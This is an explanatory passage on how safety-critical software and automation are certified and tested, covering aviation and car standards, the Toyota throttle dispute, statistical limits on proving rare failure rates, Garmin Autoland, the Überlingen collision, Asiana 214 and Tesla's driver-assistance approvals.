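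John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, argued in 2011 that the method seems to work, but that its good record may owe much to things the standard does not mention, such as experienced staff, a cautious culture and slow change from one design to the next. He warned that a company without them could follow the same standard and produce worse software. John Knight, who ran the multi-version experiment with Leveson, later argued that safety standards should state their rationale so that people can judge whether an alternative serves the same purpose.

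The little direct evidence is mixed. In 2003, Andy German reported that a British analysis of software for the C-130J military transport had found errors remaining in code certified to levels A and B, with no discernible difference between the two. This is some evidence against the extra work at level A improving software much, but the analysis covered only one aircraft and could detect only certain kinds of error.

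Standards rely on process because the alternatives are weak. Hayhurst and colleagues write that nobody has found an objective test measure of software quality. *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019) describes traceability as a proxy for safety, reliability and predictability.

### Car software and the Toyota dispute

ISO 26262 requires similar steps for car software, from safety requirements through design and code to tests, but it is less strict about methods. Its tables mark methods as recommended or highly recommended for each ASIL grade, and a carmaker that leaves one out has to justify its choice. MC/DC is highly recommended only at ASIL D. The carmaker arranges its own safety assessment, and for ASIL D the assessors must be independent of the department that developed the product. US law does not require carmakers to follow the standard.

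The first edition appeared in 2011, during a dispute over whether software had made Toyotas accelerate on their own. Toyota had recalled millions of cars in 2009 and 2010 because floor mats could trap the accelerator pedal or the pedal could stick, but many owners blamed the electronic throttle. NHTSA asked NASA engineers to investigate, and they examined the 2005 Camry's throttle system, including about 280,000 lines of code.

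Their report, published in February 2011, identified no electronic fault that would explain the dangerous high-speed incidents, but said the lack of proof did not mean the electronics could not have caused them. NHTSA also read the data recorders of dozens of crashed cars. Most had recorded no braking, which suggested drivers had pressed the wrong pedal.

In October 2013 an Oklahoma jury heard a case about a 2005 Camry that had sped off a highway exit in 2007, injuring the driver, Jean Bookout, and killing her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. Michael Barr, a software engineer who had studied Toyota's source code with a team for about 18 months, testified against the company. One task in the program calculated the throttle opening and also ran several of the safety checks. Barr said that corrupted memory, even a single flipped bit, could stop this task and leave the throttle open, and that the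 mechanism for detecting stalled software would not reliably catch the failure.

Barr also testified that NASA had worked from wrong information. Toyota had told the investigators that the computer's main memory could detect and correct flipped bits, but in the 2005 Camry it could not. Toyota had said the software used no more than 41 percent of the stack, a region of memory for temporary data. Barr's team calculated 94 percent, which left far less room before the stack overflowed into other data. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University testified that Toyota's development process fell short of accepted practice for safety-critical software.

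Toyota denied that its software had caused the crash and objected that nobody had reproduced the failure in real driving. The experts had deliberately stopped the task in a test car, which showed the effects but not how often the task stops by itself. A stopped task would have left no trace in Bookout's car, so Barr could say only that it was the more likely explanation. The jury awarded 3 million dollars in compensation, and Toyota settled before the jurors could decide on punitive damages.

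The testimony weakens NASA's finding, since part of NASA's analysis assumed protection that the car lacked. It does not establish that software caused a large share of the reported incidents, and the recorder data suggest other causes for many of them. An airliner manufacturer would have had to settle some of these questions before the aircraft entered service. For example, DO-178C's code reviews cover stack use, and the authority can ask for the evidence. Outsiders did not study Toyota's code until after people had died.

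### Which objectives a trained network can meet

*Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) compares DO-178C's objectives with what a developer can show for a network that doesn't change in service. It treats the trained network as the low-level requirements, because the network's structure and weights specify exactly what the code must calculate.

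| Evidence under DO-178C | For a trained network |
|---|---|
| Plans, quality assurance and configuration control | Available at every level |
| Tests against high-level requirements | Available, though the requirement may have to be an error rate |
| Code that performs the network's calculation | Available by ordinary methods |
| Links from low-level to high-level requirements | Not available, because nobody can say which requirement a weight serves |
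| Review of low-level requirements for accuracy and consistency | Not available by reading the weights |
| Structural coverage | Easy to achieve, but almost meaningless |

Configuration control has to cover the training data, the training settings and the weights, or nobody could reproduce the network. The links between requirements, code and tests also become less useful after a change. When a programmer alters the disagreement counter, the links show which requirements and tests the change affects, but retraining can alter every weight at once, so the developer has no obvious basis for repeating only some of the tests.

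Requirements for a network can still be testable. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026) sets thresholds for performance measures and attaches confidence intervals to them, aiming to comply with both DO-178C and ED-324, the new standard for machine learning. For the landing camera, a requirement might limit how often the estimated runway position is more than 5 metres wrong. Passing that test would support a claim about images similar to those tested, whereas testing the counter at exactly ten cycles checks the boundary set in the requirement.

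The code that runs the network is short and ordinary. It multiplies inputs by weights, adds the results, often replaces negative sums with zero, and repeats this for each layer. Reviewers can trace every line to the formula it implements. Checking that the installed program gives the same answers as the trained model is a separate step.

That simplicity makes structural coverage uninformative. Processing one image executes every line, and among thousands of sums some will be negative and others positive, so both branches run too. Dmitriev and colleagues quote a finding that "a single randomly picked test input" achieved 100 percent code coverage. The weights determine the network's behaviour, but the coverage figure would be the same if they were random. Researchers have tried counting activated neurons instead of executed lines, but in *ML meets aerospace*, Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024)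 report that this does not cover behaviour in the same way.

A manufacturer might try to avoid the tracing problem by classifying the weights as a configuration file, a category DO-178C permits for data that adjusts a program's behaviour. The standard then requires the manufacturer to verify all the behaviour that results from the file. This is feasible for a short table of settings, but Dmitriev and colleagues consider it impossible for a large network.

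Luettig and colleagues propose instead that the training data take the place of the low-level requirements. Engineers can at least link images taken in low sun to a requirement to land in low sun. But Luettig and colleagues acknowledge that a gap remains between the specified requirements and what the trained system does, since the link ends at the data. The tool qualification rules also fit learned systems poorly. A program that stores and sorts training images neither generates nor checks flight software, so it may meet none of DO-330's criteria, yet a fault in it could spoil the training or the test results.

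Dmitriev and colleagues conclude that a network can meet every objective at level D, because that level has no objectives for low-level requirements or structural coverage. Those objectives begin at level C, so the result does not apply to a landing camera that has to meet level A.

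## Test the system and calculate what the tests can show

Manufacturers test conventional systems heavily. They might also hope to establish the safety of a landing camera's neural network by testing, since nobody can tell what the network will do by reading its weights. Tests reveal faults that reviews miss and can measure how often a system fails, but measuring the rarest failures would take an impossible amount of testing.

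### A million simulated landings

An automatic landing system can land badly in a gust even when nothing is broken. EASA's *CS AWO.A.ALS.106 Performance demonstration* (2022) gives acceptable probabilities of such landings.

| Touchdown | All conditions vary as expected | One condition at its worst |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 60 m past the start of the runway | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Too far along the runway | 10⁻⁶ (beyond 823 m) | 10⁻⁵ (beyond 914 m) |
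| Outer wheels more than 21 m from the centreline | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Load above the structural limit | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Wing tip, engine or propeller touches the ground before the wheels | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁶ |

The limits leave a small margin. On a 45-metre runway, a wheel 21 metres from the centreline is still 1.5 metres from the edge.

Flight tests alone cannot measure such low probabilities, so the manufacturer simulates the landings. For each one, a program draws a random combination of wind, turbulence, weight, centre of gravity, beam error and equipment error, then calculates where and how hard the aircraft touches down. The FAA's equivalent guidance, *AC 20-191*, also includes a wind model for this purpose.

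The manufacturer must also study the ground before the runway, because the radio altimeter measures height above whatever is directly below the aircraft. EASA's examples include a hilltop runway where the ground rises at 12.5 percent until 60 metres before the threshold. An aircraft approaching at 140 knots sinks at about 12 feet per second, but over that slope its radio altimeter reading falls by about 42 feet per second. A flare law that treated this as the sink rate would raise the nose far too hard.

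Flight tests then check the simulation, typically with about 100 landings. The test pilots should fly in steady winds up to the limit the manufacturer wants approved. If they don't encounter such winds, EASA may accept four landings in at least 80 percent of that wind, provided the aircraft had control margin left and the simulation matched its behaviour. The pilots also make deliberate errors, such as approaching 5 knots too slowly or 10 knots too fast.

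EASA limits how far manufacturers can use simulation to extend flight test results. Test landings at an elevation of 5,000 feet can support approval for airports at 8,000 feet, but for an airport at 11,000 feet, the manufacturer must do the test landings at that elevation.

### Estimating the tail

With enough computing time, engineers can count bad landings directly. If one landing in a million is bad, ten million simulated landings should include about ten bad ones. Otherwise, engineers can fit a curve to fewer landings and extend it to rarer events, which is risky.

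Suppose the outer wheels are 5 metres from the middle of the aircraft, so the middle can be at most 16 metres off the centreline. If the sideways errors follow a bell curve, one landing in a million falls more than 4.9 standard deviations from the average. The standard deviation can then be at most 3.3 metres. An estimate from 100 test landings is typically wrong by about 7 percent. If the estimate is 3.3 metres but the true value is 7 percent higher, the aircraft exceeds the 16-metre limit five times as often as allowed.

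The errors may not follow a bell curve either. If one landing in 1,000 meets a wind that doubles the standard deviation, the aircraft exceeds the limit about fifteen times as often as allowed. There is a 90 percent chance that 100 test landings would include no such wind. Simulating the winds themselves avoids this problem if the wind model is right.

Engineers can also steer the simulation towards bad landings. *Efficient Estimation of Probability of Exceeding Performance Limits for Automatic Landing Systems* (Mishra, Schwaiger and colleagues, 2022) does this with a method called subset simulation. In a typical version, the program first simulates 1,000 random landings and keeps the 100 that end farthest from the centreline. It then generates more landings under similar conditions, keeps the worst tenth, and repeats. Each round reaches events ten times rarer, so six rounds reach one-in-a-million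 events after about 5,500 simulated landings. The estimate is rougher than one from direct counting, and the method can miss a failure if landings don't get progressively worse as conditions approach those that cause it.

### Emergency braking on a test track

Carmakers face a different kind of test under FMVSS 127, NHTSA's 2024 standard for automatic emergency braking, which requires a car to avoid hitting a dummy vehicle or dummy pedestrian on a track. The current text, eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, sets the test speeds.

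| Obstacle | Speed if the driver does not brake | Speed if the driver brakes too gently |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped vehicle | 10–80 km/h | 70–100 km/h |
| Vehicle moving at 20 km/h | 40–80 km/h | 70–100 km/h |
| Vehicle ahead that starts to brake | 50 or 80 km/h | 50 or 80 km/h |
| Adult crossing the road | 10–60 km/h | Not tested |
| Child emerging from behind parked cars | 10–50 km/h | Not tested |
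| Adult standing in the car's path | 10–55 km/h | Not tested |
| Adult walking in the same direction as the car | 10–65 km/h | Not tested |

The car fails if it touches the obstacle at all. The tester may choose any speed in the range, so a manufacturer cannot tune the system for one speed. Some pedestrian tests take place in darkness, with the headlights on. All tests take place on a clean, dry surface, without rain or fog, and the car never heads into a low sun.

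Two further tests check for false alarms. In one, the car drives at 80 km/h over a steel plate of the kind that covers roadworks, and in the other it drives at the same speed between two parked cars. In both tests, the system must not add 0.25 g or more, about a quarter of the hardest braking possible on a dry road, to the driver's own braking.

Most manufacturers must comply from September 2029. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' group, asked a federal court to review the standard in January 2025. The court agreed the next month to pause the case while the new administration reviewed the rule, according to Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026) in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*. On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the deadline to September 2031. The proposal is open for public comment, although NHTSA titled its announcement *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic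 Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. NHTSA's main reason for the proposal is that 2025 models had trouble avoiding contact at high speed and in low light in preliminary tests.

Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the delay unnecessary and dangerous, according to *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026). The dispute is about how well automatic emergency brakes must work, since nearly all new light vehicles in the United States already have them. *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), from IIHS, a research group funded by insurers, reports that carmakers have now fulfilled a voluntary pledge to fit them to vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds.

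### Three billion hours without a failure

How much does a run of successful tests prove? Suppose a system fails at random, at an average rate of λ per hour. The chance that it runs for n hours without failing is

e^(−λn)

If λ were 3/n, this chance would be e⁻³, or about 5 percent. After n hours without a failure, engineers can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

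A flight-test programme with 3,000 failure-free hours supports the claim that the failure rate is below 10⁻³ per hour, the limit for a minor failure. Supporting a limit of 10⁻⁹ would take 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft flying continuously. A fleet of 5,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 200 years, and changing the software would restart the count.

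By the same rule, a car that passes 30 test-track runs probably fails fewer than one in ten such runs. FMVSS 127 tests can therefore show that a car is able to stop for a pedestrian in set conditions, but not that it will do so 999 times in 1,000.

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this calculation to driverless cars. The US road death rate was about 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that their death rate was no higher, driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. Waymo's driverless fleet had covered roughly that distance by mid-2026. Estimating the cars' death rate to within 20 percent would take about 8.8 billion miles.

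Programs usually improve during testing because developers fix the faults they find. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment to project how long programs would take to reach a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour flight. One program failed on 98 percent of inputs at first and on fewer than 0.1 percent several fixes later. If that trend continued and the program ran ten times a second, as a flight-control program might, the developers would have to remove 23 faults, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs in the experiment, that time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

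Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by a different route. Suppose that before testing, engineers have no reason to think one failure rate likelier than another. After n hours without a failure, the probability that the system survives another s hours is

n ÷ (n + s)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without failing, and about a 1 in 1,000 chance of running another million.

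### What engineers know before the test

That formula assumes complete ignorance, but engineers have usually reviewed the design, traced the requirements and perhaps proved some properties of the code. Bayesian statistics can combine such knowledge with test results, but it requires a probability for every possible failure rate, which nobody can honestly specify.

Conservative Bayesian inference, developed largely at City, University of London, requires engineers to state less. They might state only that they are 90 percent confident that the failure rate is no higher than 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. The calculation then uses the least favourable assumptions consistent with that statement. To end with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 10⁻⁹ per hour, they would need the following amount of failure-free operation:

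| Confidence before testing that the rate is at most 10⁻¹⁰ | Failure-free hours needed |
|---|---|
| 50 percent | 3.3 billion |
| 90 percent | 830 million |
| 94 percent | 210 million |
| 95 percent | None |

Any feasible amount of testing adds very little confidence here, so it is enough only if the engineers were already almost as confident as they needed to be.

The method is more useful for modest claims. If engineers are 90 percent confident that a system contains no dangerous faults, and it then runs for n hours without failing, it has at least a 97 percent chance of running for another n hours without failure. Starting from complete ignorance, that chance was 50 percent. An operator could start with a small fleet and expand it as failure-free hours accumulate. But somebody still has to justify the initial 90 percent, and the method cannot check it.

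### Near misses and faster tests

Testers can also count events that happen more often than accidents. Landings that end 10 metres off the centreline are much more common than landings that end on the grass, and hard braking is much more common than crashing. If there is one crash for every 10,000 near misses, testers could estimate the crash rate from a few months of near misses.

This works only if the ratio is known and stays the same. A ratio measured with human drivers may not apply to a computer, which could brake hard less often and still crash as often. Some failures also have no near misses. A network that mistakes a taxiway for the runway can jump directly from a 1-metre error to a 150-metre error.

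Engineers can also run tests faster than real time. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system that handles one input a day could be tested sufficiently in 1.3 years if each test took a tenth of a second, but that a flight-control computer with ten inputs a second would need more than a million years of testing.

Cheap computing has weakened that objection. If 100,000 processors each simulate flight at 100 times real speed, they can cover 3 billion hours in less than two weeks. It is harder to establish that the simulation includes whatever would cause a failure. To support a claim of 10⁻⁹ per hour, engineers would have to be confident that it omits no dangerous situation that occurs more than once in a billion hours. Saab's simulators did not reproduce how roughly pilots would move the Gripen's stick, so running them a thousand times longer would not have helped.

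This problem is worse for the camera-based landing function. A few numbers describe the error in a radio beam, and authorities publish models of how those numbers vary. But an image contains millions of numbers, and no accepted model covers how glare, worn paint, snow and dirt on the lens change them together.

### A certificate for one failure in a billion

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl propose that regulators certify neural networks by statistical tests, without examining the weights. The regulator would first set an acceptable failure probability and the range of conditions it covers. The developer would then have to show that the network stays within that limit.

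Their example is a network that detects pedestrians for emergency braking, with a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour. The test has four steps:

1. Choose images in which the network correctly recognises a pedestrian.
2. Make many slightly altered copies of each, for instance with simulated glare or a scratched lens, and record how strongly the network favours its leading wrong answer.
3. If these scores follow a bell curve, perhaps after a mathematical transformation, use the curve to calculate how often the wrong answer would win.
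4. Average the results over all the images and add a margin for sampling error.

Setting the limit separately from the measurement is an advantage because it forces a regulator to say publicly how much risk is acceptable. Anyone with access to the network could also repeat the test. But the method cannot support a limit of 10⁻⁹.

The margin in the fourth step comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an average can stray from its true value. For a margin of 10⁻⁹ at 99 percent confidence, the required number of images is

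ln(100) ÷ (2 × (10⁻⁹)²) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸

Checking that many images at a thousand a second would take about 73 million years, not counting the time to make the altered copies. Counting failures directly would take 4.6 billion independent trials with no failures, or about 53 days at the same speed. Levy and Perl acknowledge that Hoeffding's bound is conservative and describe being able to calculate the sample size in advance as a benefit, but they do not give that size. For a limit of 1 percent, the formula requires only about 23,000 images, which is practical.

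The bell-curve assumption is another weakness. A statistical check on a thousand scores can confirm that the middle of the distribution has roughly the right shape, but it provides almost no information about a one-in-a-billion tail. Levy and Perl cite a test on a language model in which the method estimated robustness at 94.44 percent, when the true figure was 94.61 percent. This is accurate enough for many purposes, but the error of 0.17 percentage points is 1.7 million times 10⁻⁹.

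The calculated probability also differs from the probability that matters for safety. The test starts with images that the network already gets right, so it leaves out every pedestrian the network misses in an ordinary image. It compares a probability per altered image with a limit per hour, although a camera taking ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour. The braking example includes no measured failure rate, and Levy and Perl describe it as a proof of concept. They warn that random sampling could miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness and so certify an unsafe network.

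### Why aviation also relies on design evidence

No statistical method closes the gap between what tests can measure and what the rules require. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the levels of reliability that anyone can justify scientifically "relatively modest". DO-178C does not require manufacturers to calculate a failure rate for software. It gives no guidance on predicting reliability from measures such as code structure, because the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed" (quoted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*). Aviation authorities instead combine tests with evidence about how engineers designed and checked the system.

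Knowledge of the design also makes each test more informative. In the program that compares two altimeters, a tester can try a difference of 11 feet and expect the same result at 12 or 50 feet, because the code only checks whether the difference exceeds 10. A few tests on either side of that boundary cover every possible reading. With a neural network, nobody knows where the boundaries are. A network that locates a wet runway correctly in one image may fail on the next, where the reflections have moved.

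A manufacturer that cannot trace or review a network's behaviour therefore starts testing with less confidence and learns less from each test. In the Bayesian example, reducing the initial confidence from 90 to 50 percent raised the required failure-free hours from 830 million to 3.3 billion.

If satellite navigation and a runway database provide a good enough independent check, the network can be allowed to fail once in 10,000 landings, and about 30,000 varied landings without a failure would support that figure. But tests cannot establish that the network and the check fail independently. Butler and Finelli describe two programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours and would fail together once in 10 billion hours if they were independent. If they instead failed together once in 10 million hours, a century of continuous testing would probably not show a joint failure, so engineers have to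 base the argument for independence on the design.

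## Decide when the automation acts and when a person takes over

Designers can divide authority between automation and a person in four ways. The automation can advise and leave the action to the person. It can announce an action and carry it out unless the person vetoes it. It can act at once and let the person override it. Or it can act without anyone being able to intervene, as an airliner's digital engine control does when it meters fuel.

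An automated system that waits for a person before acting takes fewer wrong actions, but it also delays the right ones. Suppose a car's sensors raise 1,000 alarms, 800 of them for real obstacles. Suppose also that each collision counts as 100 units of harm and each needless hard braking, which can get the car hit from behind, counts as 5.

| Arrangement | Collisions (800 real obstacles) | Needless braking (200 false alarms) | Total harm |
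|---|---|---|---|
| Warn the driver | 400 | 0 | 40,000 |
| Brake after one second unless the driver vetoes it | 240 | 100 | 24,500 |
| Brake at once and allow an override | 80 | 100 | 8,500 |
| Brake at once with no override | 80 | 200 | 9,000 |

The table is based on the assumptions that warned drivers stop in time in half the real cases and that waiting one second triples the number of collisions. A car at 50 km/h covers 14 metres in that second. The override saves 500 units by cancelling half the needless braking, but five drivers pressing the accelerator by mistake and hitting a real obstacle would erase that saving. On these figures, braking at once is better than a warning, even without an override, as long as more than one alarm in nine is real.

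An aircraft's automatic landing system can abandon an approach on weak evidence, because an unnecessary climb wastes only time and fuel. Pushing the nose down on weak evidence is far more dangerous, as when MCAS did so and Boeing relied on pilots to override it.

### What Emergency Autoland does

Garmin's Emergency Autoland lands a small aircraft when its pilot cannot. The FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview* lists three triggers. A pilot or passenger can press a button. The system also activates if it has corrected erratic flying and the pilot then fails to respond to a check, or if the pilot fails to respond after the automatic descent that begins when the cabin loses pressure.

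According to AOPA, a US pilots' association, the system responds to erratic flying in three steps. A protection function first nudges the controls when the aircraft banks too steeply or flies too fast or too slowly. If the pilot keeps resisting, the autopilot levels the aircraft. If the pilot leaves this levelling mode on for long enough, Autoland takes over.

The system then looks for an airport within 200 nautical miles that has a published satellite-navigation approach. *Emergency Autoland* (Franklin, 2021), an article for EASA, lists runway length and width, distance, fuel, terrain and weather among the factors the system considers. According to Twin & Turbine (2019), Garmin's engineers gave each factor a weight. The system ranks airports with a control tower higher, but it does not check notices about closed runways. It cannot detect other aircraft or follow a controller's instructions,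 so it depends on controllers to move other traffic out of its way. If it loses the satellite signal, the aircraft flies straight ahead until the signal returns.

When activated, the system sends the emergency transponder code and a mayday call. Twenty-five seconds later it broadcasts "pilot incapacitation", the aircraft's position, the chosen runway and the time to landing. If the aircraft needs to lose height or speed, it flies a holding pattern. The system lowers the landing gear and flaps, flares, brakes along the centreline and shuts down the engine on the runway. A pilot can cancel all this with one press of the autopilot button or the disconnect button on the controls, according to AviationPros' *Garmin Revolutionizes the Aviation Industry with the First Autoland System*.

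### How Garmin got it certified

Garmin argued that Autoland did not need the redundancy of an airliner's automatic landing system, because the people on board would probably die without Autoland. Project manager Bailey Scheel said in The Air Current's *Emergency Autoland puts Garmin on the bleeding edge of autonomous flying* that "the catastrophic event's already happened".

Suppose a lone pilot becomes incapacitated once in a million flight hours, and Autoland fails in one such emergency out of 100. The rate of fatal outcomes falls from one in a million hours to one in 100 million. A failure rate of one landing in 100 would be unacceptable in a system that landed the aircraft every day.

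The FAA and EASA broadly agreed with Garmin. The company has not disclosed which requirements the regulators relaxed or the software's design assurance level. The FAA still required extensive flight tests and an analysis of failures, and after the 737 MAX crashes it wanted to be sure that pilots could easily deactivate the system. Garmin avoided neural networks. Its engineers said they could have used computer vision but chose an algorithm whose every decision they could explain and repeat.

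The first certification came in May 2020. A Garmin spokeswoman told Aerospace America that a version for routine landings would be much harder to certify.

### The first emergency landing

On 20 December 2025, a Beechcraft King Air B200 (N479BR) left Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers. It lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet. The pilots put on oxygen masks, and the automatic descent engaged, followed by Autoland. The aircraft broadcast that its pilot was incapacitated, then landed safely at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver.

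Both pilots were conscious. In King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation*, the operator's chief executive, Chris Townsley, said they chose to leave the system on because they were in cloud and icing over mountains and did not know why the pressure had failed. They were ready to take over. The FAA's description of the triggers implies that neither pilot responded to the system's check, perhaps because they were busy with their masks. The system broadcasts the same incapacitation message whatever the trigger, so controllers could not tell from it that the pilots were conscious.

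The flight manual limits Autoland to emergencies caused by pilot incapacitation, although US rules let a pilot break any rule to the extent an emergency requires. The Air Current reported that the pilots could transmit only on the emergency frequency unless they cancelled Autoland. The manual did not mention that the system cannot abandon a landing and try again, which a pilot monitoring it would need to know. Garmin had designed Autoland for people who could do nothing, and its executive Phil Straub said the company was learning from the event.

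The FAA said it was investigating. The NTSB said only that it was collecting information to decide whether the event met its criteria for an investigation, according to AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes (Updated)*. The FAA later told The Air Current that its findings could lead to new training and procedures. Neither agency appears to have published findings.

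By October 2026, more than 2,500 aircraft had Autoland, but this was still its only recorded real-world activation (Daleo, 2026, *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*). From one success in one attempt, we can be 95 percent confident only that the system works in more than 5 percent of such emergencies. Most of the evidence for its reliability therefore still comes from Garmin's tests and analysis.

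### Opposite orders over Überlingen

Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, which exchanges signals with nearby aircraft. If two are about to collide, it tells one crew to climb and the other to descend. In the basic version, the system only advises, and the pilots fly the manoeuvre themselves.

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev and a DHL Boeing 757 were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, in southern Germany. A Swiss controller, working alone across two screens, noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS commanded the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew obeyed TCAS, but the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, who did not know what TCAS had advised and repeated the order. The aircraft collided 36 seconds after the first TCAS commands, killing all 71 people on board.

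Either instruction could have worked if both crews had followed the same source. Germany's accident investigators found that the international rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's operations manual treated the controller's instructions as more important than TCAS. In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization changed its procedures so that pilots must follow TCAS even when a controller tells them to do the opposite. This priority makes sense because TCAS coordinates the two aircraft, which works only if both crews comply.

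Airbus later developed an autopilot mode that flies the TCAS manoeuvre, which the pilots can override. This removes the delay while a startled pilot decides which instruction to follow.

### A throttle that had stopped controlling speed

On 6 July 2013, the pilot flying Asiana flight 214 to San Francisco believed the automatic throttle would maintain the Boeing 777's speed. The weather was clear, but the airport's glide-path transmitter was out of service and the aircraft was too high. At about 1,600 feet the pilot, who had 43 hours of experience on the 777, selected a mode for changing altitude. The altitude set on the panel was 3,000 feet, so the aircraft began to climb. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle.

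Moving the levers by hand put the automatic throttle into a "hold" mode, in which it stopped moving them. The speed fell from a target of 137 knots to 103 before the crew tried to climb away. The aircraft hit the seawall in front of the runway, and three of the 307 people on board died.

The NTSB blamed the crew's handling of the descent and failure to monitor the speed. It also found that Boeing's manuals and Asiana's training had not described the automation's complexities well enough. In most modes the 777's autothrottle would have become active again at low speed, but not in the mode the crew was in. Certification pilots had questioned the same behaviour on the Boeing 787 before the crash. The override worked as designed, but it also turned off a protection the pilot was relying on.

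### Supervising a car or waiting for its request

UN Regulation 171 covers driver assistance that can steer, brake and change lanes while the driver remains responsible and watches the road. The car has to monitor the driver and warn them after they look away for about five seconds, then escalate the warnings. If the driver still does not respond, the car has to stop itself.

Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping on motorways at up to 130 km/h. The driver may stop watching the road but has to remain available. When the system reaches its limits, it prompts the driver to take over and keeps driving in the meantime. If the driver doesn't respond, the system must wait at least ten seconds after the prompt before beginning a controlled stop, except in a severe failure. It also has to handle an imminent collision itself.

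At 130 km/h a car covers 361 metres in those ten seconds. A system approved under Regulation 157 therefore has to detect most of its limits well in advance or handle them without the driver. Under Regulation 171, the driver also has to catch errors that the car gives no warning of.

### How quickly people take over

Takeover times vary widely in experiments. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers in a simulator to resume control when nothing urgent was happening. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, and longer on average when they had been reading. Ten seconds would have been too short for some of them, so the automatic stop is needed.

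Drivers take over faster when they have less warning, but not necessarily better. Christian Gold and colleagues (2013) gave drivers either five or seven seconds' warning of an obstacle, and those with five seconds decided sooner but took over less well. A later analysis of 129 studies by Bo Zhang and colleagues (2019) found average takeover times from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds, with shorter times in urgent situations and longer times when drivers were using a handheld device. Steering can also stay unsteady after the driver takes the wheel. Natasha Merat and colleagues (2014) found that drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to regain stable control of their steering.

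Supervision requires people to notice rare problems without being prompted, which they do poorly. In 1948 Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a pointer for two hours and report occasional double jumps. They missed about 16 percent of the jumps in the first half-hour and more than 25 percent afterwards. Raja Parasuraman and colleagues (1993) had people monitor an automated system while doing other tasks. People detected about 33 percent of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, compared with 82 percent when its reliability varied.

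Keeping a driver's eyes on the road does not fully solve this. Trent Victor and colleagues (2018) had 76 people supervise a highly reliable car on a test track for about half an hour, until the car failed to avoid an obstacle. Reminders kept the drivers looking ahead with their hands on the wheel. Twenty-one of them saw the obstacle but still hit it, apparently because they expected the car to avoid it. A camera that checks where a driver is looking cannot detect that expectation.

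### Tesla's approval in Europe

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, brakes and follows a route while the driver watches. RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, approved it in April 2026 after more than a year and a half of testing, and stressed that it does not make the car self-driving.

The Dutch approval of Tesla's FSD combines Regulation 171 with exemptions under Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval rules. heise's *Tesla's FSD approved in the Netherlands* explains that this article lets a member state approve technology that no common rules cover yet. At first the approval was valid only in the Netherlands.

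The evidence included 1.6 million kilometres on European roads and more than 4,500 track scenarios, according to Electrek (2026). At the US road death rate, human drivers would cause about 0.01 deaths on average over that distance, so the road tests provide almost no evidence about fatal crashes. In *Questions regarding the Approval of FSD Supervised*, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaign group, asked how reliably the system detects a driver who is holding something and which version of Regulation 171 the RDW had applied.

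Popa (2026) reported in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* that Tesla asked the authorities to keep the safety file sealed, so outsiders cannot easily check the answers. Emails obtained by Reuters show that Tesla also pressed the RDW to scale back its review and objected to a €365,000 bill, according to Lambert (2026) in *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show*.

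In November the RDW approved changes Tesla requested, including a new name, Tesla Assisted Driving. *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reports that the software may now exceed a speed limit by at most 10 percent, down from 50.

According to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026), EU member states may vote on 15 December on wider approval of Tesla's driver-assistance software. Approval needs at least 15 of the 27 states, representing 65 percent of the EU's population. Germany's transport minister supports it (Stan, 2026, *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software*). Italy's endorsement in November brought the number of supporting states to 12 (Prior, 2026, *Tesla (NASDAQ: TSLA) Sits Three EU Votes Short Of FSD Approval*).

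### Tesla in US investigations and courts

Tesla needed no approval to sell the same kind of system in the United States, so scrutiny there came after the system was on sale. In 2023 Tesla recalled about 2 million cars to strengthen Autopilot's checks on drivers. NHTSA then found that in more than half of the Autopilot crashes for which it had enough data, the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds before the crash.

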